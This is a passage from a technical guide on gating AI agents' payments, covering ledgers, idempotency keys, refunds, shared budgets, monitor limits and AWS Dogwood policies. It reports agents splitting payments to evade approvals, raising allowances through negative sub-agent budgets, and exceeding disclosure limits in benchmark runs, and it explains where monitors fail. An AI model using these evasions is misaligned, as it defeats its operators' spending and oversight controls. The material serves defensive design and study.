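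The gate must save the reservation to disk before it contacts the bank, just as the executor marks an approval as used before it pays. If the gate crashes between these two steps, the money stays reserved, so the gate may block later payments unnecessarily but won't exceed the limit. A second record, saved just before the gate sends the payment, helps it recover. If that record is missing after a crash, the payment was never sent, and the gate can release the money without asking anyone.

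A payment that is still uncertain at 11:55 p.m. may complete after midnight, so a gate that enforces a daily limit should carry the payment's reservation into the new day's total. If the gate clears the reservation with everything else at midnight, the late payment won't count on either day.

### Retrying without paying or counting twice

If the gate queries the bank and gets no answer, it may have to send the payment again. The bank may then pay twice, or the ledger may count one payment twice. If the gate makes a new reservation for each attempt, four attempts at one $450 invoice use up $1,800 of the budget, even if the bank pays only once.

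Both the bank and the ledger therefore need to recognise the repeat. An idempotency key, the label that marks a repeated request for the bank, can do the same for the ledger. The gate uses the key to find the existing reservation, so in the outline this lookup comes before the limit check.

Asking the bank whether the payment arrived is no substitute for a key. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves this by comparing two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the first request never arrived, and the agent has to send it again to complete its task. In the other, the first request is still travelling, so the agent finds no payment and sends it again, and then both requests go through. Waiting before the check works only if there is a known limit on how long a request can take. With a key, the late original and the retry count as the same request, so at most one takes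 effect.

Single-use approvals can still let an action run twice if the system issues a new one for each attempt. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds but the reply is lost, so the agent asks again, receives a fresh token and transfers another $500. One confirmation has authorised two transfers, even though each token was used only once. The paper proposes keeping a permanent record of each confirmation, which moves from "issued" to "prepared" before the transfer and to "committed" after it. A repeated request returns the existing record, and a retry uses the key attached to it. An ordinary ledger on a server gave the same protection as the paper's signed tokens, so the protection depends more on the record than on the form of the token.

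*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If the blocks last an hour, an attempt at 10:59 and a retry at 11:01 have different keys, and the company may pay twice. A second agent that takes over the task would also produce a new key. If the contents omit the invoice number, two genuine $450 invoices from one supplier would share a key, and the bank would treat the second as a repeat. Creating the key once, when the gate makes the reservation, and saving it there avoids all three problems.

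Keys also expire. Stripe may delete one after 24 hours, and a request that reuses it after that counts as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises businesses to retry with the same key and details within 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened. A payment that fails on Friday evening is therefore unsafe to retry automatically on Monday. If a bank doesn't accept keys, the gate can still limit how many payments it authorises, but it can't guarantee that a retry won't pay twice. For large amounts, it should keep the reservation and have a person check the account.

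A key doesn't protect the budget by itself. In the race, the two $150 payments were different operations with different keys, so the bank would have been right to make both.

### Refunds and reversals

Releasing a reservation is safe because no money was spent. Subtracting a refund from the total is riskier, even after the bank confirms it, because the original payment went through. Li's benchmark counts a double charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it. Zhu and Wang treat a refund as a new action that may itself fail or cost money, not as evidence that the agent stayed within its budget.

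If refunds restore the budget, a dishonest supplier can help an agent exceed it. Suppose a hijacked agent pays the supplier $1,800, the supplier refunds it, and the agent pays another $1,800. If the refund then bounces, the company has lost $3,600 despite a $2,000 limit. Even if every refund clears, the agent can repeat the cycle all day, and the company loses a transfer fee each time.

Refunds for earlier payments create another loophole. Suppose a company with a $2,000 daily limit has spent $1,800 today and receives a $1,500 refund for a payment it made last month. If the gate subtracts the refund from today's total, leaving $300, agents can spend another $1,700, bringing the day's spending to $3,500. A refund should reduce only the total that included the original payment, and only once the refund can no longer be reversed. A second limit that ignores refunds would stop the repeated cycle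 of payments and refunds.

The gate should also reject negative amounts, since subtracting one increases the budget. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a system for agents that hand work to one another, accepted them, so an agent could raise its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative one. The next version fixed this.

For other kinds of exposure, a reversal should lower the running total only if it removes the harm. Restoring a deleted file from a backup does this, so the deletion can reasonably stop counting against the deletion budget. A recalled email should still count, because the recipient may have kept the records it contained.

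### Sharing a limit without a central check

A single ledger becomes a bottleneck when agents in several regions must consult it before every payment. The company can divide the limit in advance, as the SEC allows brokers to do, but fixed shares leave money idle. A bounded counter improves on this by letting regions transfer unused allowance. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes the method, which builds on O'Neil's. Applied to a budget, each region calculates

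allowance = starting share + received from others − sent to others − spent.

A region can pay an invoice if its allowance covers the amount, and it has to contact another region only when its allowance is too small. Suppose the company splits its $2,000 limit equally among four regional offices, and London receives most of the invoices, each for $150.

| Step | London | Paris | New York | Tokyo | In transit | Spent |
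|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| London pays three invoices | $50 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $0 | $450 |
| Tokyo sends $300 | $50 | $500 | $500 | $200 | $300 | $450 |
| London receives it | $350 | $500 | $500 | $200 | $0 | $450 |
| London pays two more | $50 | $500 | $500 | $200 | $0 | $750 |

Every row adds up to $2,000. A payment moves money from an allowance to the spent column, and a transfer moves it between offices, so neither changes the total. Since no allowance can fall below zero, total spending can't exceed $2,000, even when all four offices pay at the same moment. Tokyo must subtract the $300 before London adds it. London must also accept each transfer only once, because otherwise a repeated message would increase the total budget.

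Dividing a limit can leave some of the money unused. Without transfers, the four offices could pay at most twelve $150 invoices between them, one fewer than under a central total. If all the invoices arrived in London, it could pay only three, and the other offices' $1,500 would go unused. In an extreme case, Khan's three sub-agents each received 20 of the 60 units, less than the 31 each had to reserve, so none could make a call. With a budget of 100, each received about 33 and all three went ahead.

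The same arithmetic applies when an agent delegates to sub-agents. In Concordat, a sub-agent's allowance comes out of its parent's, so the two can't spend the same money. Giving every sub-agent a copy of the parent's remaining budget would recreate the original race condition.

If Tokyo stops responding, the other offices can't safely reclaim its allowance, because Tokyo may be cut off from them but still connected to its bank. As with an uncertain payment, the allowance has to stay assigned to Tokyo until Tokyo answers or the company can prove that Tokyo can no longer spend it.

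### When the ledger is unavailable

A gate will eventually lose contact with the ledger that holds the total. Zhu and Wang prove that no procedure can then guarantee both that spending stays within budget and that every gate can still spend whatever remains. Suppose $150 of the budget is left, unassigned, and two gates lose contact with each other and with the ledger. If each can pay a $150 invoice on its own and both receive one, both will pay, because neither can detect the other's request, and the company will overspend by $150. The company can avoid this only by deciding beforehand which gate may spend the money.

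That leaves a choice between stopping all payments and letting each gate keep approving them up to a small limit. Suppose there are four gates and each may approve up to $150 in payments during an outage.

| Policy during an outage | Most the company can spend in a day | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all payments | $2,000 | Every invoice waits |
| Use allowances taken from the limit in advance | $2,000 | Each gate can pay one $150 invoice, but only $1,400 is available centrally on ordinary days |
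| Use allowances on top of the limit | $2,600 | Each gate can pay one $150 invoice, and the full $2,000 is available centrally on ordinary days |
| Continue without a total | No limit | Work continues as usual |

The third policy can be reasonable if the company knows that its real limit is $2,600. The fourth removes the protection just when something has gone wrong, and an attacker who can cut a gate off from the ledger can trigger this deliberately.

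Each gate has to save its local spending total to disk. If it keeps the figure only in memory, every restart gives it another $150. It should also wait for the central ledger to deduct a new allowance before spending it, even if the outage lasts past midnight. Otherwise, several short outages could release more money than one long one.

The size of the allowance depends on how much harm a delay would do. A late supplier payment may bring a small fee, which can justify an allowance for routine invoices. Deleting a database or granting administrator access can usually wait, and a mistake would be much harder to undo, so the allowance for those actions should be zero. A gate that can't reach the ledger may also be unable to check who recorded or approved an invoice. It should therefore use its allowance only for invoices whose history it already holds, and only if no other gate can pay them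 during the outage.

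## What a record of past actions can and cannot reveal

Even a complete and correct ledger can't reveal every violation. If agent A records invoice 117 and then approves it, the two entries prove that A broke the rule against doing both. But some rules concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances, and a record of what it did can't settle that. The ledger may also show twelve payments of $450 without showing whether somebody split a larger payment to avoid a limit or had twelve separate invoices to pay.

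### Violations that one history proves

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each passes the check on single purchases, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

This is one example of what Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, call a compositional authorisation failure. Let a run be everything an agent does on one task, from start to finish. The failure consists of one run, or a pair of runs, in which every action passes its own check but which breaks a policy that covers the whole. The policy has five parts:

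- **Intent:** the agent keeps to the user's task.
- **Purpose:** what it discloses depends only on information that the task entitles it to use.
- **Provenance:** its outputs don't draw on forbidden sources.
- **Consent:** its disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both one by one and in total.
- **Delegation:** it uses borrowed authority only after a fresh check.

As with consent, a single run can prove that an agent exceeded a cumulative limit. The violation happens at a specific moment, here the third purchase, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. A gate that tracks the running total can therefore refuse that purchase. The same is true of separation of duty, where the violation happens when agent A tries to approve its own invoice.

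A daily limit may cover several agents and many tasks. The gate then has to combine their histories, but it still needs only a record of what happened.

### The calendar assistant

The purpose rule is different. In Pandey and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy, but not why. Slots 10 and 11 are both free. In one run, the busy time is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free and busy, but the busy time is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11.

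Both offers are acceptable because the user is free at both times. But the two runs differ only in why the user is busy, so the assistant's choice must have depended on that reason. Someone who knew this pattern could infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user had an interview.

A payment agent could leak information in the same way. Suppose it negotiates discounts for early payment and must not reveal the company's cash balance. If it asks for 2% when cash is plentiful and 3% when cash is short, each request looks normal, but a supplier who noticed the pattern could infer the balance.

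Pandey and colleagues write the rule as a condition on every pair of runs, *t* and *t*′:

if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then *α*(obs(*t*)) = *α*(obs(*t*′)).

Here low(*t*) is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, and hi(*t*) is the sensitive context, such as the full calendar. The function *D* keeps only the part of that context the agent may use, in this case which slots are free. The agent's disclosure is obs(*t*), and *α* keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered but not the wording. Two runs that match in everything the agent may use must also match in what it discloses.

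### Why a single run is never enough

A monitor can't enforce this rule by checking single runs. Any run compared with itself has the same inputs and the same disclosure, so the condition holds. A single run therefore never breaks the rule on its own, and a monitor that flags one has raised a false alarm. A monitor that never raises false alarms must let every run through, including both runs of any pair that breaks the rule, so it detects no violations.

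The argument doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so a more capable model or a more detailed log makes no difference. But it relies on counting an alarm as false whenever the flagged run is compliant by itself. This may seem too strict, because if the assistant does leak, an alarm on one of its runs looks justified.

Pandey and colleagues answer this with a second result, about agents that behave partly at random. One assistant might choose between the free slots by tossing a coin, and another according to the reason for the busy time. Both will sometimes offer slot 11. A monitor that sees one such offer has the same evidence in both cases, so it must either flag the harmless assistant or miss the one that leaks the reason. Comparing many runs gives only statistical evidence, because a coin can produce a misleading streak.

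A company can instead accept false alarms. It could block every disclosure an assistant makes after reading the reasons in a calendar, but this would stop nearly all the assistant's meeting proposals. The company could also compare runs, either while the agent works or in an audit afterwards.

Withholding information from an agent is often simpler than detecting whether the agent has leaked it. If a scheduling assistant receives only a list of free slots, the times it offers can't depend on why the others are unavailable. A company can also keep its cash balance from the agent that negotiates discounts. An agent denied information can't use it for legitimate purposes either.

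### What each kind of monitor can detect

Pandey and colleagues arrange monitors in levels, each able to observe more than the one below. They divide the five concerns into eight kinds of violation and use a solver to look for examples that each level would miss.

| Level | What the monitor can also observe | Violation it can now detect | Kinds still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | The current action only | None | 8 |
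| P1 | The user's intent | An action outside the task | 7 |
| P2 | Purpose labels on data | Use of data labelled for another purpose | 6 |
| P3 | The origin of data | Output from a forbidden source | 5 |
| P4 | Consent for each action | A single disclosure beyond consent | 4 |
| P5 | Delegated authority | Use of authority without a fresh check | 3 |
| P5+ | Running totals | Permitted disclosures that together exceed consent | 2 |
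| P6 | Labels followed across systems | Labelled data reaching an outsider | 1 |
| P7 | Other runs with the same purpose | Disclosure that depends on a hidden reason | 0 |

The order of the middle levels reflects a choice about how to divide the concerns. The last step doesn't depend on that choice, because a monitor that observes only one run can't detect the calendar leak without false alarms, however much it observes about that run.

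The paper also places six existing safeguards on the ladder. The two strongest, Fides and SAFEFLOW, reach P6 and miss only the calendar leak. The other four reach P5 at most, so they would also miss an agent that exceeds a cumulative limit. These placements are based on the most each published design could support, not on tests of the software, so the real products may detect less.

The missing running total is the more urgent gap for a company with an accounts-payable agent. The company needs a counter to keep that total and a second run to catch the calendar leak.

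### One agent with three guards

Pandey and colleagues tested a violation that is visible in a single run. They gave an agent running on Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total, and ran it 60 times under each of three conditions.

| Guard | Runs in which the agent exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Judges each action's purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Keeps the running total | 0 of 60 |

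Chance could easily explain the difference between the first two results. Judging each action's purpose didn't help because every disclosure, taken alone, served the task. The guard that tracked the total also blocked none of the 60 harmless runs in each of two control conditions, though with samples this small the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.9%.

The zero is close to guaranteed, because the guard refuses any disclosure that would take the total past the limit. The 22 is more informative, because the agent exceeded the limit in more than a third of its runs without anyone attacking it. A second agent, based on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit under any condition. A company that tested only the second agent might conclude that it didn't need a running total, then be unprotected when it changed models.

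### Nine judges, with one run and with two

Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge the calendar leak. They wrote ten versions of the scenario and ran each three times, so every model judged 30 cases. When the models saw one action at a time, eight of them never blocked the leak. Kimi-K2.6 blocked it in three cases, but it also blocked one of 30 harmless cases, so the three blocks were probably due to general caution. All nine models blocked an openly forbidden email every time, so they weren't simply approving everything.

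When the same models were given both runs together, eight flagged all 30 leaks. Llama-4-Maverick flagged only 17, so a model may fail to use the necessary evidence even when it has it. Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models flagged harmless pairs, which matters because two harmless runs can differ for many reasons.

Their audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to such a false alarm. An early analysis of 80 scheduling runs found a consistent difference that depended on the hidden reason. Inspection showed that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions, and that the analysis program had counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. When they compared only the slots, they found no leaks, which puts the true leak rate in this scenario at no more than about 3.7%.

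### The cost of comparing runs

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measured how much a second run helps. In the main test, a customer asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and a fault may cause the assistant to give another customer's instead. If both addresses look plausible, the reply contains no sign of the fault.

Xu's measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks that a monitor blocks and the share of clean replies that it approves. Guessing scores 50%. Unlike the earlier proof, this measure allows for monitors that raise some false alarms. For any monitor that sees one run,

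balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different leaks and clean replies look. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never look alike. With a TV of 0.2, even a perfect monitor can't score above 60%.

The models scored 50.5% on average when they saw one reply. Telling them to imagine a second run didn't help (50.4%), because the imagined answer matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Seeing a real second run raised the score to 65.8%, and an explicit rule for comparing the two raised it to 90.0%. The models also missed leaks that one reply did reveal, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. Most of the models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may do better on the obvious leaks, but no model can do better than guessing when leaks and clean replies look identical.

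Anyone comparing runs has to decide which differences should count. Xu tried comparing only the requested detail and also tried comparing the whole reply.

| Comparison | Leaks caught in the requested detail | Leaks caught elsewhere in the reply | Clean replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

A model may word the same answer differently each time, so a broad comparison flags most honest replies. A narrow comparison works well only if the company knows where a leak would appear.

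An auditor can remove some of this variation by controlling the second run. *CascadeLedger* (2026), a method for auditing systems that choose which language models to call, replays a decision with the same visible information, remaining budget and random seed, but changes one hidden item at a time. If the system acts differently before it could legitimately have seen the changed item, it must have had access to that item some other way.

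A company could test the discount agent this way by replaying a negotiation with a different cash balance and comparing only the percentage the agent asks for. The replay would need a simulated supplier and bank so that it didn't send real offers or payments. This is practical as an occasional audit but would be slow and expensive to run for every action.

### What a history can leave out

A check can miss a violation even within a single run if the ledger lacks the relevant facts. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions against rules, uses facts from the whole run. In its tests, two systems that checked only the pending action missed about half of the violations. But VIGIL missed a case in which an agent ran a script that was supposed to create a secure archive but instead created an unencrypted file and deleted the original. The history recorded that the agent had run a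 script, but not what the script did.

Kurady and colleagues point out that a total can also be wrong because an earlier step changed what it counts. In their example, an insurer requires a manager to review any application with three or more exceptions. An application starts with four. One step corrects an address, another removes a duplicate and a third dismisses a discrepancy as too small to matter. Each decision is defensible, but only one exception remains at the final check, so no manager reviews the application.

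One recommendation is to calculate cumulative totals from the original records instead of the agents' summaries. For payments, the authorisation gate should add up the amounts it sent to the bank, not the amounts an agent reports. This calculation is impossible if an earlier step deleted the original records.

A model that has all the facts may still fail to connect them. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a model the complete log of messages from many sessions and asked it to find attacks. The share it detected fell by about half when the evidence was visible only across sessions, even though the log was well within the amount of text the model could read. A version that kept only the 50 most relevant messages did better. The test had just 54 scenarios in each of two sets and used models from one company, so it supports only the general conclusion that a model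 may overlook a pattern in a long log. A counter that totals payments doesn't become less reliable as the log grows.

### When splitting avoids an approval

Splitting a large action into smaller ones can defeat a separation-of-duty rule as well as a spending limit. In an example from *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), a company requires two approvals for any transfer of $5,000 or more. An attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within 30 minutes, moving $24,000 without needing a second approver.

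The company can prevent this by applying the threshold to the day's total for each destination. The first $4,800 transfer would pass, but the next would bring the total to $9,600 and need a second approval. This check doesn't depend on whether anyone meant to avoid the rule.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared this kind of exact check with two alternatives. Agents tried to get around a $500 daily limit by splitting transfers or changing the limit. A gate that checked each action separately scored 50% with four of the five models that produced usable results. A language-model judge scored between 43% and 100%, depending on the agent's model. The gate that kept an exact total and restricted who could change the limit scored 100% with all five and blocked no legitimate transfers.

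Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations, and the perfect score follows from the design, since the splitting attacks succeeded only if they exceeded the limit. The timings are more useful, with the judge taking about 15 seconds per decision and the exact calculation less than half a millisecond.

Even with an exact total, the company can't detect a fake supplier whose payments stay within the limit. It has to look for unusual patterns, which honest agents also produce.

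### A test of fraud detection

In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) of Gordon AI tested how well software can find such patterns in payments by AI agents. They built both the benchmark and the detectors. The benchmark contains twenty classes of fraud, including splitting, overcharging by genuine sellers and agents that follow planted instructions. The traffic is artificial, but they based its prices and failure rates on 1,647 real service operations and 1,068 real payments.

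The detectors give each session a risk score and flag it for review if the score is above a threshold. Srivastava and Paul set the threshold using only honest traffic, aiming to flag no more than 10% of it, a limit they call the review budget. The detectors flagged 6.5% of sessions in new honest traffic, and 7.6% and 7.2% in two repetitions with fresh data.

The detectors have to share one review budget. When seven detectors each had their own 10% allowance, they sent 47% of sessions for review in total.

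The table gives the results for some of the classes. Recall is the share of fraudulent sessions that the detectors flagged.

| Type of session | Sessions tested | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Payment over the agent's own limit | 29 | 0.90 |
| Gradually increasing payments | 26 | 0.89 |
| Splitting | 30 | 0.53 |
| Unusually rapid payments | 37 | 0.11 |
| Overcharging by a genuine seller | 36 | 0.03 |
| Rotating payees | 27 | 0.00 |

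With about 30 sessions in each class, these figures could be off by 0.19 either way, so the true recall for splitting could be from about a third to nearly three quarters. In eight of the twenty classes, the detectors did no better than the 6.5% they would flag by chance.

The detectors caught gradual increases in spending easily because they compare each payment with the agent's usual spending. Overcharging was harder to detect because honest prices also vary. In the benchmark, 14.6% of honest purchases cost at least 15% more than the quoted price, and the detectors would have to flag many of these purchases to catch more overcharging.

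Rotating payees defeated the detectors completely, but it wouldn't get around a limit on the total an owner's agents spend. That total includes every payee, so the limit can cap the loss even when the pattern goes unrecognised.

A detector's recall means little without its rate of false alarms. When Srivastava and Paul changed the review budget, overall recall changed too.

| Review budget | Overall recall |
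|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.69 |

When fraud is rare, even a modest rate of false alarms can produce many more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose ten of 1,000 sessions involve splitting and the rest are honest. At the rates in the benchmark, the detectors would flag about five of the ten and 64 of the 990 honest sessions, so about one in 14 flagged sessions would involve splitting.

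### Whose history the detectors used

To compare a payment with earlier ones, a detector needs a way to link them. In the real payment data, every settlement identified the agent, but only 0.47% identified the session. A detector that kept a separate history for each session would have had no history to use for more than 99% of payments. Srivastava and Paul therefore kept a history for each agent instead.

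Every detector got the same results to three decimal places with and without session labels, so the results don't depend on labels that real data lacks. This also suggests that each fraud in the benchmark was complete within a session, since a longer history would otherwise have helped. The 0.53 result for splitting is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would catch an agent that makes one small payment a day for a month.

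Keeping a separate history for each agent has its own weaknesses. A new agent has no history, and refusing payments for that reason would block every new customer. A seller can also shift what counts as normal by raising prices slowly. A fixed limit applies from an agent's first payment and doesn't change with the agent's behaviour.

### Double payments

The benchmark also includes unintended losses. In its traffic, 20.3% of payments fail at first. Agents retry 70% of those, but only 35% of the retries reuse the original idempotency key. The other 65% result in double payments, or about 92 for every 1,000 payments.

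Duplicate payments were much easier to detect than most of the fraud. Each intended purchase has its own fingerprint, so the detectors can distinguish paying twice for one purchase from buying the same service twice. They flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had paid twice by accident, and all 28 cases in which a seller provoked retries to collect extra payments.

The record can't show whether a duplicate payment was an accident or a fraud, because the record looks the same in both cases. The gate should stop the second payment either way.

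### When a review costs more than the payment

Half of the real payments were for $0.007 or less, and 99% were for $0.25 or less. Srivastava and Paul assume that having a person review one payment costs $1.00, 143 times the median payment. At that price, running the detectors costs more than seven times the value of the payments they protect. At $0.10 a review, it still costs 1.3 times their value.

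The problem disappears with larger payments. The table shows the total cost, including the fraud the detectors miss, as a multiple of the value protected.

| Median payment | Cost as a multiple of the value protected |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

For payments above about $0.50, most of the cost comes from missed fraud rather than reviews, so the accounts-payable company can afford to have someone look at a suspicious $450 invoice. A company whose agents buy data for fractions of a cent can't check payments this way. Srivastava and Paul suggest that such a company review an agent only after enough evidence against it has built up.

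A spending limit is another way to decide when a review is worthwhile. If an agent that makes $0.007 payments must stop for review after every $20 it spends, it can make about 2,850 payments between reviews. A $1.00 review then costs 5% of the amount it covers.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Because Srivastava and Paul wrote both the frauds and the detectors, they could have made the frauds easy for their own software to find. To reduce this risk, they checked that irrelevant features, such as the length of a session, couldn't identify any class of fraud, and that honest and fraudulent behaviour overlapped. They also weakened their detectors by known amounts and confirmed that the benchmark ranked the versions in the right order.

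The poor results are reassuring, since a benchmark designed to make the detectors look good would be unlikely to leave eight classes at chance. The high scores deserve more caution because the frauds follow fixed patterns, while a real attacker could adapt after seeing which payments the company stops. The real data also came from only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments, so other companies' agents may behave quite differently.

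### Limits and suspicion

The ledger doesn't record why an agent split a payment, but the agent's written reasoning sometimes reveals it. Srivastava and Paul gave a language model a sentence stating a plan to split a payment to stay under a limit, and it returned a risk score of 0.95. Garak, a widely used scanner for attempts to manipulate models, scored the same sentence 0. Across the benchmark, however, the language model caught only 53% of sessions with such plans and flagged 13.3% of honest ones. It also can't detect a plan that the agent doesn't write down.

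American banks face the same uncertainty with cash deposits just under the $10,000 reporting threshold. FinCEN and other regulators said in October 2025 that banks don't have to file a suspicious activity report only because a transaction is near the threshold, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025). They need some reason to suspect unlawful activity. Banks should still watch for customers who divide cash across days or institutions, as Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, explains. A senior Treasury official said it was inefficient to spend time and money on reports about legitimate businesses, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*.

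A gate that flagged every payment just under its $500 cap would also raise false alarms, such as one every month for a supplier that charges $495. Several payments just under the cap to a new supplier in one afternoon would be better grounds for suspicion, though they too could be legitimate.

The company can therefore use limits and detectors for different decisions. The gate should refuse payments that break a hard limit, because the calculation is exact and the limit caps the loss. A detector that is wrong about most of the sessions it flags shouldn't block payments by itself, but it can help a person decide which agents or suppliers to examine first. The detector will often miss a false supplier, but the limit still restricts how much that supplier receives each day.

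## Enforcing both rules at a gate between the agent and its tools

A company repeats Knight Capital's mistake if it writes the separation and spending rules into a policy document or the agent's instructions but does not enforce them on each payment before it reaches the bank.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose agent A, which Ruth owns, asks to pay $450 for invoice 117. Another of Ruth's agents recorded the invoice, Omar approved the payment 20 minutes ago, and Ruth's agents have paid out $1,350 in the last 24 hours.

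1. The gate authenticates the caller. It verifies A's credential and looks up A's owner in the company's register. It ignores any claim about identity in the request itself, because the model wrote the request.
2. It loads the history, which consists of every earlier step on invoice 117 and the running total for Ruth's agents.
3. It tests separation. The payment needs an unused approval for exactly this action from a party separate from A, and Omar's approval qualifies.
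4. It tests the total. The new total would be $1,350 + $450 = $1,800, which is within the $2,000 limit, so the gate reserves the $450 in the same step.
5. It decides. The payment passed both tests, so the gate sends it to the bank. Without an approval, the gate would have refused the request or held it for a person.
6. It records the outcome. The ledger already contains the request and the decision, and the gate now adds the bank's reply.

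The two tests need different histories. Checking separation requires a record of everything that has happened to one invoice, perhaps over several weeks and involving several agents. Checking the total requires a record of one owner's recent payments across all invoices. A gate that stores only one agent's recent actions is missing part of both histories.

### The only route to the bank

The gate must be outside the model because a model's decisions vary and an attacker can influence them. Oracle, which has built a prototype gate for its cloud service, starts from the rule that "an agent never approves its own action".

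A gate outside the model protects nothing if the agent can go around it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says its gate, AgentCore Gateway, covers all tool traffic that passes through it, but an agent that calls the bank directly with a stray key bypasses the gate. The company using the agent therefore has to keep the key with the gate and block the agent's direct network access to the bank. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that AWS Greenlight, a service for writing and checking agents' rules, denies access to tools and network destinations by default.

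The company can also enforce rules at the bank, in the wallet that holds the money, or in the database that holds the invoices.

| Place | What it has the information to check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Every tool call that passes through it, with its arguments and caller | Calls that take another route |
| Bank or wallet | Every payment from the account, by any route | Who recorded and approved the invoice |
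| Invoice database | Who performed each step on an invoice, however long ago | Payments that don't start from an invoice |

The gateway or the database should therefore enforce separation of duty, and the gateway should enforce the cumulative limit, with a second limit at the bank. If the gateway's limit is $2,000 a day and the bank's is $2,500, a thief with a stolen key can take at most $2,500 a day. Setting the bank's limit slightly higher keeps small timing differences from blocking genuine payments.

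Enforcing a limit in the payment system also means it can be checked just before money moves. Dakota, a payments provider, lets agents pay under mandates, which are standing permissions with caps and expiry dates. It checks every cap when a payment is about to go out, so a recurring payment that has come to exceed its mandate fails. A gateway that checked only the request to set up the schedule would not catch that payment.

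### Cedar and Dogwood

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules that depend on what an agent has already done. Dogwood builds on Cedar, AWS's earlier language for access rules. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a principal to take an action on a resource. The gate allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. If a company connects a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, no agent can use the tool, which is safer than letting every agent use it.

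Cedar evaluates one request at a time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that the same request always gets the same answer, whatever came before it. A Cedar rule can therefore cap individual payments but not their total.

Dogwood adds a second kind of condition, which starts with "when temporal" and refers to recorded events. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the gateway records a request event when it authorises a call, a response event when the tool returns successfully, and an error event when a policy refuses the call or the tool fails. Before Cedar decides, the Dogwood interpreter evaluates the temporal condition against these events and passes the result to Cedar as one more fact about the request. Existing Cedar policies work in Dogwood without changes.

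AWS's *Temporal policies* lists four operators.

| Operator | What it tests | Example for payments |
|---|---|---|
| formerly within | Whether a matching event occurred in the window | An approval in the last hour |
| since within | Whether a condition has held since an earlier event in the window | No payment since the approval |
| count | How many matching events the window contains | No more than five payments |
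| sum | The total of one field across those events | No more than $2,000 paid |

AWS illustrates the first operator with an agent that sells shares. The policy permits a sale only if an approval tool returned "approved" within the previous hour for the same stock and the same number of shares. If somebody approved the sale of 100 shares and the agent tries to sell 1,000, no approval event matches the request, so no permit applies and the gateway refuses the sale.

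That policy has two gaps for a company that wants separation of duty. The approval stays valid for the whole hour, so the agent could sell 100 shares again and again. The policy also doesn't check who gave the approval.

### Writing the two accounts-payable rules

The first gap is easy to close with "since within", which can require that no payment has gone through since the approval. The second is harder because AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that AgentCore identifies a session by the caller's identity together with a session identifier, so Omar and agent A get separate sessions even if they use the same session identifier. Omar's approval therefore never appears in A's history. Although every recorded event has a field for the principal that made the request, a rule that looked in A's history for another caller's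 approval would refuse every payment.

Making the approval a tool that agent A calls avoids this problem. A service behind the tool shows the payment to Omar, authenticates him, applies the test for separate parties and returns its findings. The gateway then records the findings in A's own session. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses this kind of tool for a bank where an agent needs a supervisor's approval for any refund over $500.

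The following policies are an untested illustration. They follow the patterns in AWS's authoring guide, but the tools and their fields are invented.

```
// Pay only with an unused approval from a separate party
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Payables___pay_invoice",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"GATEWAY-ARN"
)
when temporal {
    !AgentCore::Action::"Payables___pay_invoice"::response{
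        eventResource: resource,
        input.invoiceId: context.input.invoiceId
    }
    since within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Payables___get_approval"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.invoiceId: context.input.invoiceId,
        input.payee: context.input.payee,
        input.amount: context.input.amount,
        output.approved: true,
        output.separateParty: true
    }
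};

// Refuse any payment that takes the 24-hour total above $2,000
forbid (
    principal,
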